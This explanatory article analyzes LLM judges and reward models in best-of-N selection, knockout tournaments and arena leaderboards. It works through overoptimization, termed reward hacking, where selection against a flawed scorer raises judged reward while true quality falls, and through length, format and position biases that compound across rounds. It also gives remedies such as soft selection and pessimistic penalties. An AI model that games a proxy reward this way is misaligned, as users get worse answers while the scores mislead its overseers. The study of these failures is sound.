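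The right measure depends on the consequences of a mistake. Win rate suits a chat product meant to give answers people prefer. If the consequences depend on how bad an answer is, as with code that runs unattended, expected quality is the better measure, and choosing N well may not be enough.

### Judged and true reward in experiments

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its verdicts and used these for best-of-N sampling. The small models' own scores kept rising with N, while the true reward rose and then fell. This pattern is called overoptimization or reward hacking. A simple formula fits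 the true reward:

gain in true reward = d × (a − b × d), where d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N)

The distance d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from ordinary ones, and a and b are constants fitted for each reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000.

Because d grows very slowly with N, overshooting the best N loses little of the gain under this formula. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that value. If it peaks at N = 100, about 92% of it remains at N = 1,000 and 56% at N = 60,000, and it reaches zero only at around N = 5 million. The flaw in the invented example above is much more damaging because the judge always ranks a sample with that flaw first.

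Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak and slowed the decline. Reward models of every size stayed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

Small reward models can also lower accuracy on real tasks. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, to choose among answers from Llama 3.2 3B. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

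Huang and colleagues raised N much further, to 8,192, with answers from the small model Phi-3-Mini. On the same kind of mathematics problems, selection by OASST lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer. Three larger reward models, with 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters, raised it by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%. A large N therefore doesn't by itself lower accuracy, although these figures don't show whether accuracy with the better judges had peaked at a smaller N.

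Recent language-model judges have done well at moderate N. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that selection by two open-weight judges improved open-ended answers by 7.8 points at N = 4 and 17.2 points at N = 40, with no sign of a peak. The final grader was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of one of the judges, so some of the gain may come from preferences the two share. In code and mathematics, where correctness can be checked, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that judges without a reference answer overstate the correctness of the answers they select, even when selection involves no training.

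In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of an uncertain grader by adding known errors to an accurate one. A robot's control model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the sequence that scored best for progress and safety. The researchers then added errors to the simulator, such as random errors of about 10 centimeters in the positions of objects, and rescored the chosen sequences without those errors.

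| Result over 60 test cases | One candidate | 75 candidates, disturbed simulator | 75 candidates, accurate simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Attempts with a safety violation | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

Selection with the disturbed simulator still helped on average. It kept about half of the improvement in safe completion but only a fifth of the reduction in violations.

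Some individual tasks got worse. When the robot had to place a frying pan, raising N from 5 to 75 increased the predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while the true reward of the same movements fell from 0.004 to −0.001. Khattar and colleagues picked such tasks to illustrate the effect, and each had only ten attempts per setting. In a more systematic test, they applied a strict safety filter to the same recorded situations at different values of N. The number of unsafe movements that passed as safe, which no filter based on the simulator's own predictions can catch, rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75.

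### Agreement within a prompt

Even without a damaging flaw, a judge may capture little of the possible gain. In the GPT-5 experiment from the first section, marks had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but only 0.27 within prompts, and selection captured 21% of the possible gain. Landesberg also reports where the variance comes from. Differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's marks and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation is then:

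√(0.74 × 0.81) × (correlation between prompt averages) + √(0.26 × 0.19) × (correlation within prompts)

Differences between answers to the same prompt contribute only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. If GPT-5 had given all four answers to a prompt their average mark, the overall correlation would have been about 0.48, but selection would have been no better than chance.

Landesberg compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

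| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

For every judge, the share of the gain that selection captures is close to the within-prompt correlation between scores and quality. The bell-curve model predicts this, because in it both equal σ_Q/σ_S. A team can therefore roughly forecast its gain from a sample of prompts with several expert-scored answers each.

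The sample has to contain answers as similar to each other as those the judge will choose between. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share captured rose from 21% to 67%, although it was no better at telling the similar answers apart. Rescaling the marks without changing their order doesn't help either, because the same answer still wins.

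Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and at least two answers tied for the top score on 99% of 500 sampled prompts. Averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with ties to 29%, but raised selection accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly made more difference. On 7,000 matched pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and GPT-5 captured 61.2% of the possible gain, up from 21.1%. Its separate marks had often been too coarse to show differences it could detect. They had tied on 3,662 pairs where the reference scores favored one answer, and direct comparison picked that answer in 78.5% of these pairs.

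The 61.2% is probably too optimistic for ordinary use, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. It also applies only to choices between two answers. When Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs among four answers instead of scoring each answer separately, the share of the gain they captured fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. These samples are small, but the drops are reason enough to test pairwise judging on the actual task before running the extra comparisons. A knockout tournament needs only three comparisons for four answers, but it has other problems.

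### Limiting the amplification

The remedies specific to best-of-N all make selection favor the highest score less strongly. Three of them replace the N-fold limit on amplification with one that does not keep growing with N. In the table, R is the highest possible score, and the examples use scores from 0 to 1.

| Method | An answer becomes at most this many times as likely | Example for N = 100 |
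|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N | 100 |
| Random draw from the top 1/M of answers | M | 10 for M = 10 |
| Soft selection with sharpness β | N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−βR)) | 17 for β = 3 |
| Pessimistic sampling with strength c | about R/c | 10 for c = 0.1 |

The simplest remedy is to keep best-of-N but limit N. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, prove in a simplified model that with a misaligned judge, results can peak at a finite number of samples, and they found the same pattern with Llama 3 8B on school mathematics. A team can look for that number with the expert checks described in the previous section, but it can differ between prompts. Using a single N therefore gives up gains where the judge is reliable and still allows some damage where it is not.

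Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction of answers. With M = 10 and N = 100, the method picks one of the ten highest-scoring answers. In the example with the 1% flaw, a flawed answer then wins about 10% of the time instead of 63%, and the win rate is about 86%, higher than best-of-N achieves at any N. Their Theorem 5 bounds the loss by Mε + E_M + 1/N, up to a constant, so extra samples no longer weaken the guarantee.

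However, the method ignores differences within the top fraction. With a perfect judge and M = 10, the win rate cannot exceed about 95%, while best-of-100 reaches 99%. The team also has to choose M, which is no easier than choosing N. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice unless a team needs quality not to fall as N grows.

Soft selection gives each answer a chance of winning proportional to e^(β × score). When β is zero, the choice is random, and when β is very large, the method is effectively best-of-N. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) derive bounds that show when soft selection helps. Their bound for best-of-N depends on the judge's largest error on any answer, while their bound for soft selection depends on an average that gives large errors extra weight. In their experiment with a weak reward model, quality declined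 at large N, and soft selection reduced the decline.

Soft selection sacrifices a lot of quality when the judge is accurate. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the judge is perfect, and the pool is very large, soft selection with β = 3 returns answers with an average quality of about 0.72, while best-of-N approaches 1. Drawing at random from the top twentieth of the pool limits amplification to a similar degree and gives an average quality of 0.975.

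Khattar and colleagues tested soft selection with 75 candidates. The best settings raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% with one kind of simulator error, from 47.8% to 52.2% with another, and from 44.5% to 45.8% with noisy object positions. The best β differed for each kind of error. The first two results exceed the 49.8% that ordinary best-of-N reached with the accurate simulator, so soft selection may also have corrected for something else, such as a score that covers only the next five steps. With 600 attempts per setting, part of the difference could be due to chance.

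Pessimistic methods give a high score less weight when the answer is unusual. The version by Huang and colleagues draws N answers and calculates a cutoff score from them. It then accepts answers at random, with a probability proportional to how far each score exceeds the cutoff. With the right degree of pessimism, this method reaches the theoretical limit for expected quality, and drawing more samples doesn't weaken the guarantee. It needs roughly 1/s samples, while best-of-N needs roughly 1/s^(2/3). For s = 0.001, that is about 1,000 samples instead of 100.

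In Huang and colleagues' experiments with Phi-3-Mini, pessimism helped most with weak judges. On school mathematics with OASST, it turned the 5.6% drop in accuracy into a 0.9% gain. With the strongest reward model, it gained slightly less than best-of-N, 12.4% against 13.1%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. The results also used the best strength of pessimism for each case, which a team would have to find itself.

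Yu and colleagues consider that method too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers alike. They instead train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers, and use its prediction error on a new answer to estimate how unfamiliar that answer is to the reward model. They then subtract a multiple of this error from each answer's score and select the answer with the highest result. The table shows accuracy at the best N and at N = 512, with OASST as the reward model.

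| Selection by | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6% → **81.1%** | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → **11.9%** | 22.9% → **22.1%** |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on school mathematics, the only material its network had trained on. On the other two sets, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. This suggests that OASST's scores made selection worse there, so the results are weak evidence of how much the penalty would improve a strong judge.

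A penalty on unfamiliar answers can also reject a correct but original answer. It offers little protection against biases toward padding or markdown, because both are common in ordinary answers.

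## Knockout tournaments

In a knockout tournament, a judge compares answers in pairs and only the winners advance. Every match removes one answer, so a bracket of N answers needs N − 1 matches. A round-robin, which compares every pair, needs N(N − 1)/2. For N = 1,024, that is 1,023 matches for the knockout and 523,776 for the round-robin. Each knockout round halves the number of answers, so 1,024 answers need ten rounds, and all the matches in a round can run at once.

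Judges often detect differences when comparing answers side by side that they miss when scoring them separately, as GPT-5 did with the tied answers in the previous section. But differences in length or formatting may also stand out more in a direct comparison, and Landesberg cites evidence that comparison can amplify a judge's biases on some tasks.

### How a fixed preference compounds

Suppose that all the candidates are equally good, and that when an answer in markdown meets one in plain prose, the judge picks the markdown 55 times in 100. If only one of 1,024 answers uses markdown, it has to win ten such matches in a row. Its chance is 0.55¹⁰, or 0.25%, while a fair chance would be 0.5¹⁰, or 0.10%. The ratio is 1.1¹⁰, so the markdown answer is 2.6 times as likely to win as it should be. In general, if the judge picks the favored answer with probability q:

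advantage of a lone favored answer = (2q)^(log₂ N)

Each doubling of the pool adds a round and multiplies the advantage by 2q again.

When many answers have the feature, they also meet each other, and those matches don't change their share of the field. If x is the share of favored answers in one round, the expected share in the next is:

x² + 2x(1 − x)q = x + (2q − 1) × x(1 − x)

The x² term represents matches between two favored answers, and the next term represents mixed matches that the favored answer wins. If favored answers start as half the field, their share rises to 52.5% after one round, 62% after five and 73% after ten.

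The table also includes the judge with the 2-point length bias from the first section. If that judge gives both answers new scores in each match, a long answer beats an equally good short one 61% of the time.

| N | Rounds | Lone favored answer, 55 to 45 | Share from half the field, 55 to 45 | Lone favored answer, 61 to 39 | Share from half the field, 61 to 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 1.3 times | 57% | 1.8 times | 66% |
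| 64 | 6 | 1.8 times | 65% | 3.3 times | 80% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 2.6 times | **73%** | 7.5 times | **91%** |

A bracket amplifies the preference more than a single round of scoring. If the judge scored each of the 1,024 answers once, with the bonus that produces a 55-to-45 preference, and returned the highest, the one favored answer would win about 1.8 times as often as it should. In a bracket, the judge scores each finalist ten times with fresh noise each time, so some of the noise averages out but the bias doesn't. Averaging more marks within each match has the same effect. If the 2-point judge averages 25 marks per answer in every match, a single long answer among 1,024 equally good ones wins 44% of brackets.

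Position bias can compound in the same way if the software always shows one side of the bracket first. Guan and Du found that GPT-5-mini, comparing solutions written by GPT-5.2, picked the one shown first only 32% to 36% of the time. Among eight equally good solutions, one that was always shown second would win 26% to 31% of brackets instead of 12.5%. Running each comparison in both orders, as Guan and Du do in their tournaments, removes this advantage.

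The bias compounds less when answers differ in quality, because a much better answer wins despite it. This protection fades in later rounds, where the remaining answers are closer in quality.

### A precedent in research on promotion

Organizational psychologists studied this kind of compounding long before language models were used as judges. In 1996, Martell, Lane and Emrich simulated a company with several levels, in which performance ratings slightly favored men and the best-rated employees were promoted. Over repeated rounds of promotion, the small bias in ratings produced a large gap between the numbers of men and women at the top.

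*Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) modeled companies of different sizes. The largest had seven levels, with 20,160 managers at the bottom and one chief executive. Women made up more than half of the lowest level, because more of them stayed there, and their share fell at higher levels. Smaller companies kept more women near the top, partly because fewer competitions separated the top from the bottom, as the formula for brackets would predict. Bias alone did not reduce women's share of the upper levels to the 17% that the researchers had set as a target, even with the stronger of the two biases tested.

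*Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* (Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald, 2024), a replication, shows further limits on the 1996 result. The large disparity took decades of ordinary promotion cycles to appear, and it required a constant gap between men's and women's average ratings, equal variation in the two groups' ratings, and rare, random departures. The effect was smaller when departures depended more on performance. A difference in how widely the two groups' ratings varied could matter more than a difference in their averages.

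Most of these limits don't apply to a bracket of answers. An answer leaves only by losing, the judge's bias stays constant, and ten rounds may take minutes. The point about variation still applies. If a judge's marks for long answers vary more than its marks for short ones, long answers can be overrepresented among the winners even if they get no bonus on average.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

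Compounding changes which answer wins but doesn't necessarily make the winner much worse. If the judge adds a fixed bias to each answer and makes no random errors, the answer with the highest Q + B wins every match, whatever the draw. The bracket then returns the same answer as best-of-N, so the earlier 2ε limit on the selection loss applies.

The loss can be much larger if the judge's errors depend on the pair. A judge might prefer answer A to B for its clarity, B to C for its detail and C to A for its tone, so no single score per answer can explain its verdicts. Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues (2015; first published in part in 2009) analyze the worst case in *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons*. In their model, the judge is always right when two candidates differ in quality by more than a threshold δ, but any closer comparison can go either way. They cite biased judges in sports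 as one motivation for the model.

Suppose δ is 2 points and eight answers meet in this bracket:

1. In the first round, the pairs are 76 and 74, 72 and 70, 70 and 70, and 70 and 70. The judge wrongly prefers the 74 to the 76, and the 72 wins its match.
2. In the second round, the 72 beats the 74, and one of the 70s beats another.
3. In the final, a 70 beats the 72.

In a knockout tournament, a judge that never misjudges a gap of more than 2 points can still pick a winner 6 points worse than the best answer. If the judge errs only on pairs within δ points of each other, the best remaining answer can lose only to one within δ of it. The quality of the best remaining answer therefore falls by at most δ per round, or δ × log₂ N over a tournament of N candidates. For 1,024 candidates, that is 10δ. A fixed bias of at most ε in each answer's score can reverse only pairs within 2ε of each other,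 so δ = 2ε. In that case the total loss is at most δ, however many rounds there are, because the judge's errors all agree with a single ranking.

The worst case requires an unlucky draw, and software usually draws at random. Acharya, Falahatgar and colleagues (2016), in *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators*, leave open how far the winner of a randomly drawn knockout can fall below the best candidate. In their simulations, the gap could exceed 3δ, and the probability of this did not approach zero in large pools. The risk is greatest when many candidates are within δ of the best one remaining, because the best one is then likely to face one of them.

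Purely random errors are easier to handle. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* proves that a knockout with repeated matches can find a nearly best candidate with as few comparisons as any method, up to a constant factor.

### Designs that limit the loss

A round-robin that returns the candidate with the most wins never returns one more than 2δ worse than the best. Suppose y is more than 2δ worse than the best candidate. Any candidate that y beats is at most δ better than y, so it is more than δ worse than the best candidate and loses to it too. The best candidate also beats y, so it has more wins than y, and y cannot come first. No deterministic method can guarantee a loss of less than 2δ. If three candidates beat each other in a circle, their results are identical, and the one the method returns might be 2δ worse than the best.

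Cheaper designs reach the same bound or come close to it. The table compares them for 1,024 candidates.

| Design | Largest possible loss | Comparisons for N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 10δ | 1,023 |
| Knockout with saved candidates | 3δ, with 90% probability | Up to about 337,000 |
| Repeated small round-robins | 2δ | At most 65,536 |
| Quick-select | 2δ | Fewer than 2,048 on average |
| Full round-robin | 2δ | 523,776 |

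The method of repeated small round-robins comes from Ajtai and colleagues. It runs a round-robin among 32 candidates, compares the one with the most wins against every other remaining candidate, and removes those that lose to it. It repeats this until at most 32 candidates remain, then picks the winner with a final round-robin.

Acharya and colleagues analyze the other two. Their modified knockout saves a random sample from each round, and the saved candidates play the last survivors in a round-robin. The sample makes it likely that the round-robin includes an answer close to the best, but it has to be so large that the method is useful only for pools far bigger than 1,024.

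Quick-select needs fewer comparisons. It picks one candidate at random, compares it with all the others, keeps only those that beat it, and repeats until one is left. The best candidate can lose only to a candidate within δ of it, and any that survive that round are at most δ worse than the candidate it lost to. Quick-select averages fewer than 2N comparisons if the judge's verdicts don't depend on earlier matches, which is a reasonable assumption when each comparison is a separate call to a model. But one random misjudgement between candidates far apart in quality can eliminate the best one, so a noisy judge would still have to repeat its comparisons.

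None of these designs corrects a consistent bias. Without noise, they all return the candidate with the highest apparent quality.

Real judges seem closer to the consistent case. Guan and Du checked triples of solutions and found that a single judge's three pairwise verdicts fitted a ranking in 89% to 98% of triples, compared with the 75% expected from coin flips. This is mild evidence that errors rarely accumulate over rounds, but the test can't detect bias, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would score 100%.

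### A guarantee that failure vanishes

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, prove that a knockout can become as reliable as a team likes. A model writes N solutions, and in each match the judge compares the pair K times and the majority decides. The proof makes two assumptions about the problem:

1. The model writes a correct solution with probability p_gen, which is above zero.
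2. For every pair of a correct and an incorrect solution, the judge picks the correct one with probability of at least p_comp, which is above one half.

The chance of returning a wrong answer is then at most:

(1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × e^(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²)

The first term is the chance that no solution is correct. The second accounts for the chance that a correct solution loses in one of the rounds. If one solution in ten is correct and the judge is right 60% of the time, a tournament with 64 solutions and 320 comparisons per match has at most about a 1.1% chance of picking a wrong solution.

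Their second theorem fixes K and increases only N. If p is the chance that a solution in one round is correct, then in the next round it is at least:

p + (2p_comp − 1) × p(1 − p)

This is the same equation that described the spread of markdown, except that here the judge favors correctness. The guarantee holds because a slight preference for correct answers compounds with each round, as would a slight preference for any other feature.

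A biased judge breaks the second assumption. Suppose that half the solutions are correct, the others are wrong but better formatted, and the judge prefers the wrong one in 60% of comparisons between the two kinds. The chance of a correct winner then falls from 50% to 23% for N = 64 and 11% for N = 1,024. Adding votes per match makes this worse. With 25 votes, a correct solution beats a wrong one only 15% of the time, compared with 40% for a single vote. The assumption must hold for every pair, so it fails if the judge reliably prefers even one kind of wrong answer.

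Chen, Pan and colleagues call the assumption "somewhat restricted and non-robust" and propose a league as an alternative. Each solution is compared with K random opponents, and the league selects the one with the highest average win rate. The league can select the correct solution even if the judge always prefers a certain wrong one to it, as long as the correct solution does better against the rest. It fails if a wrong solution has the highest average.

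A league can also fail where a knockout succeeds. For example, a tenth of the solutions might be correct and beat each wrong one 55% of the time, while one wrong solution always beats the other wrong ones. The correct solutions then win about 55% of their league matches, but that wrong solution wins about 94% and takes first place. In a large enough knockout with enough votes per match, a correct solution would probably beat it.

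In experiments on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, a knockout using two open-weight models together raised accuracy from 45% to 55% as N grew to 64. The two formats gave similar results overall. When the researchers kept only questions on which some but not all solutions were correct and the judge had seemed better than chance, accuracy in new runs rose from 55% to 80% before leveling off. Stricter filtering brought accuracy closer to 100%. This fits the theory that extra computation helps only on questions where the judge picks correct solutions more often than chance. But the filter requires knowing the right answers, so a team can't apply it to new questions.

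### Tournaments with language-model judges

Guan and Du ran knockouts among eight solutions to problems in mathematics, chess and general knowledge. Five judges voted on each match, and each looked at a different aspect of the solutions, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge. The knockouts beat three other ways of choosing a solution, including a reward model and a majority vote over final answers, in 14 of 15 combinations of task and model.

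The benefit depended on asking different questions. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, the aspect judges chose correct GPT-5.2 solutions 82.7% of the time. A tournament that asked one judge which solution was better reached 66.7%, and asking that judge five times per match raised it only to 69.3%. Repeating a question reduces noise, but varying the questions can also offset errors that the same question would repeat. The aspect prompts may also have been better instructions. Pairing answers in a bracket is not enough to make selection reliable, since the tournament with five votes per match on the generic question did worse than a majority vote over final answers in six of the ten comparisons that Guan and Du's results allow.

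Guan and Du also deliberately added a preference for short solutions by giving a judge of conciseness three of eight votes. The chosen AIME solutions became 13% to 16% shorter, while accuracy on the two mathematics sets fell by at most three problems in any setting. They present this as a way to serve users' wishes, but a team that tracks only accuracy would find it hard to notice an accidental preference of the same strength.

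Most of the remaining errors on mathematics occurred because no solution was correct. The judges mattered more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. With 16 GPT-5.2 solutions per question, 28% of questions had at least one correct solution, and the tournament failed to select one in 45% of those cases. When a match on this set paired a correct solution with an incorrect one, the panel picked the correct one 78.4% of the time. At that rate, a lone correct solution would win all four rounds only 38% of the time.

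Knockouts can do especially badly when most candidates are wrong. *Joint Consistency* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled many models' solutions to 30 AIME questions. The table shows accuracy for pools drawn from the three, ten and thirty weakest models.

| Models in the pool | Random solution | Knockout | Ratings fitted to all pairs of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.2% | **9.3%** | 27.0% |
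| 10 | 26.9% | 40.9% | 60.0% |
| 30 | 52.1% | **83.6%** | 60.7% |

With three models, the knockout did about half a question worse than a random pick. It did about five questions worse than the fitted ratings, which is a more meaningful difference. In another example, the correct answer was eliminated in the second round because the judge gave it a 40% chance against a wrong one, and the format gave it no way back. But in the pool of thirty, the knockout did better than the fitted ratings, so comparing every pair isn't always safer.

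Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Knockout LLM Assessment*, used brackets to score answers rather than pick a single winner, averaging the marks each answer received over its matches. With three Llama models as judges, the average correlation with experts rose from 0.405 to 0.475. For translations marked by the largest model, however, it fell from 0.397 to 0.268. Marks were also less accurate for translations that survived the first round (a correlation of 0.15) than for those eliminated in it (0.23). Some of that drop is to be expected, since survivors are more alike and harder for any judge to separate, but later rounds consist entirely of such comparisons.

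### Other tournament formats

Some formats give a candidate another chance after a defeat. In double elimination, a candidate is eliminated only after two losses. In a Swiss tournament, everyone plays in every round against an opponent with a similar record, and the candidate with the best record wins. Guan and Du compared these formats with single elimination on two chess tasks: naming a legal square for a move and finding a strong move.

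| Format | Matches for N = 8 | Legal square, GPT-5.2 | Legal square, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Strong move, GPT-5.2 (pawns) | Strong move, Gemini 3.1 Pro (pawns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single elimination | 7 | 70.0% | 98.7% | 1.982 | 0.166 |
| Swiss | 12 | 70.3% | 98.0% | 1.940 | 0.173 |
| Double elimination | 14–15 | 72.3% | 99.0% | 1.905 | 0.194 |
| Round-robin | 28 | **75.7%** | – | – | – |

The Swiss results should match single elimination apart from chance, because after three rounds with eight candidates exactly one is undefeated, and it has won the same kind of matches as a knockout winner. The differences between those two rows show how much the figures vary by chance. Double elimination's lead of 2.3 points for GPT-5.2 is larger than those differences, but it amounts to seven problems out of 300, and the format did worse at finding strong moves with the same model.

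The round-robin made a clearer difference. A single GPT-5.2 answer was right 57.3% of the time, and 80% of the problems had a correct answer among the eight. Single elimination closed 56% of the gap between those figures, and the round-robin closed 81% with four times as many matches. Guan and Du consider single elimination good enough. That is reasonable when matches take a lot of compute, but with only eight candidates many teams could run all 28.

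Swiss pairing is more useful when a team wants to rank the whole field. *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical search, uses it to pair 150 documents for comparison by a language-model judge. After a random first round, the judge compares each document with a new opponent that has a similar number of wins. This concentrates the judgements on close comparisons, which are the most informative for ranking the documents but also the most likely to be decided by a small bias.

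## Arena-style ratings and leaderboards

Unlike a knockout, which eliminates the loser of every match, an arena uses all the results to rate each model. If a judge consistently prefers one model's way of writing, that preference raises the model's rating.

### How a preference becomes rating points

The Bradley-Terry model gives each candidate a strength, θ, and assumes that:

log-odds that A beats B = θ_A − θ_B

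The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Multiplying the strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts them to Elo points.

Suppose two models are equally good, but the judge picks one 55 times in 100 because of its style. The log-odds are ln(55/45), or 0.20, which is 35 Elo points. The ratings converge to apparent quality, Q + B, so the favored model ends up 35 points above the other. This bonus stays the same size in a larger arena, whereas it would compound in a bracket.

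More votes reduce the random error in a rating but not the bias, so they only make a wrong gap look more certain. Against evenly matched opponents with known ratings, a rating based on m battles has a standard deviation of about 347/√m points, which is 35 points after 100 battles and about 6 after 3,000.

| Judge's preference between equally good models | Bonus in Elo points | Battles after which the bonus exceeds the noise (approximate) |
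|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 7 | 2,500 |
| 52 to 48 | 14 | 625 |
| 55 to 45 | **35** | **100** |
| 60 to 40 | 70 | 25 |

The family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured, 6.7 percentage points on average, would be worth about 47 points between equal models.

Gaps at the top of a leaderboard can be much smaller than this. Arena, the best-known public leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), lists the strongest text model at each price. A version of the list from September 2026 or later gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 1506, Claude Opus 4.6 1505, Muse Spark 1.2 1500, Gemini 3.8 Flash 1493 and GLM-5.3-Flash 1475. A 51-to-49 preference would lift Muse Spark from third to first. A 55-to-45 preference would lift GLM-5.3-Flash to first, though it costs about 1/190 as much as the leader. The list doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which joined the text leaderboard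 in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*.

Some leads are large enough that such a bias would not erase them. In June 2026, the newsletter writer Doroshenko recorded a 98-point lead for Claude Fable 5 on Arena's coding leaderboard.

### Human voters and automated judges

People cast the votes on Arena's text leaderboard, so a style bonus there would come from the voters' taste. A preference for long answers is part of Q if the leaderboard is meant to predict which answers users will like, but part of B if it is meant to find the model that is most often correct. Wu and Aji (2025, *Style Over Substance*) had people and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

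Other leaderboards copy the format but replace the voters with a language model. Arena describes one of them, Arena-Hard, as a fixed set of 500 prompts with an automated judge and no human labels. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites a correlation of 98.6% between Arena-Hard's results and Chatbot Arena's.

A correlation that high is possible even when a bias reorders the leaders. If true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points and a random half of the models receive a 35-point bonus, the biased ratings still have a correlation of 0.985 with the true ones, mostly because they still separate strong models from weak ones. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) also gives reason for caution, as it found that automated judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of alignment.

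The two kinds of leaderboard are starting to mix. Since October 2026, a language-model judge has decided which of an agent's command-line calls count as failures in one of Arena's agent rankings, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Many models moved in the ranking when Arena made the change, though it revised the scoring formula at the same time.

### Length and style as covariates

The usual correction adds the suspected feature to the regression:

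log-odds that A beats B = (θ_A − θ_B) + γz, where z = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

The coefficient γ measures how much a difference in length helps the longer answer. The strengths, θ, then describe how the models would compare if their answers were equally long. Dividing the difference by the total length makes 20 extra words count for more when the answers are short. A 40-word answer against a 20-word one gives z = 0.33, while 520 words against 500 gives 0.02.

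Dubois and colleagues introduced a correction of this kind in 2024 for AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. When they told the baseline model to be concise or verbose and compared those answers with its ordinary ones, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and its length-controlled win rate from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the leaderboard's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

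Chatbot Arena began adjusting its ratings from human votes for style in August 2024. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang controlled for length and for the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Of these features, length had by far the largest effect. Arena later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes style control in another arena with human voters.

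These regressions can estimate γ because the same model sometimes writes more than its opponent and sometimes less, while its strength stays the same. But γ also includes the effect of anything else that differs between a model's longer and shorter answers. For example, Li and colleagues note that a worked explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Correcting for length would then take away credit the model deserves. For this reason, they call their analysis observational and propose randomized trials.

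The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena switched its search leaderboard back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model after noticing that style affected search answers differently from chat answers.

### Why comparisons cannot isolate a fixed feature

Some features never vary. Each answer in a fixed pool has one length and one format, and a model may use headings in every reply. Xu and colleagues prove that pairwise verdicts alone cannot show how much of a candidate's rating comes from such a feature. Their model of the judge is:

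log-odds that the judge picks A over B = (Q_A + cx_A) − (Q_B + cx_B) + κ

Here x is 1 for candidates with the feature and 0 for the others, c is the judge's preference for the feature, and κ is its preference for whichever answer it sees first. The systematic bias B of a candidate is therefore cx. The proof takes two lines:

1. Choose any number δ, replace every Q with Q + δx, and replace c with c − δ.
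2. Each candidate's total is now (Q + δx) + (c − δ)x = Q + cx, the same as before, so the predicted chance of every verdict is the same too.

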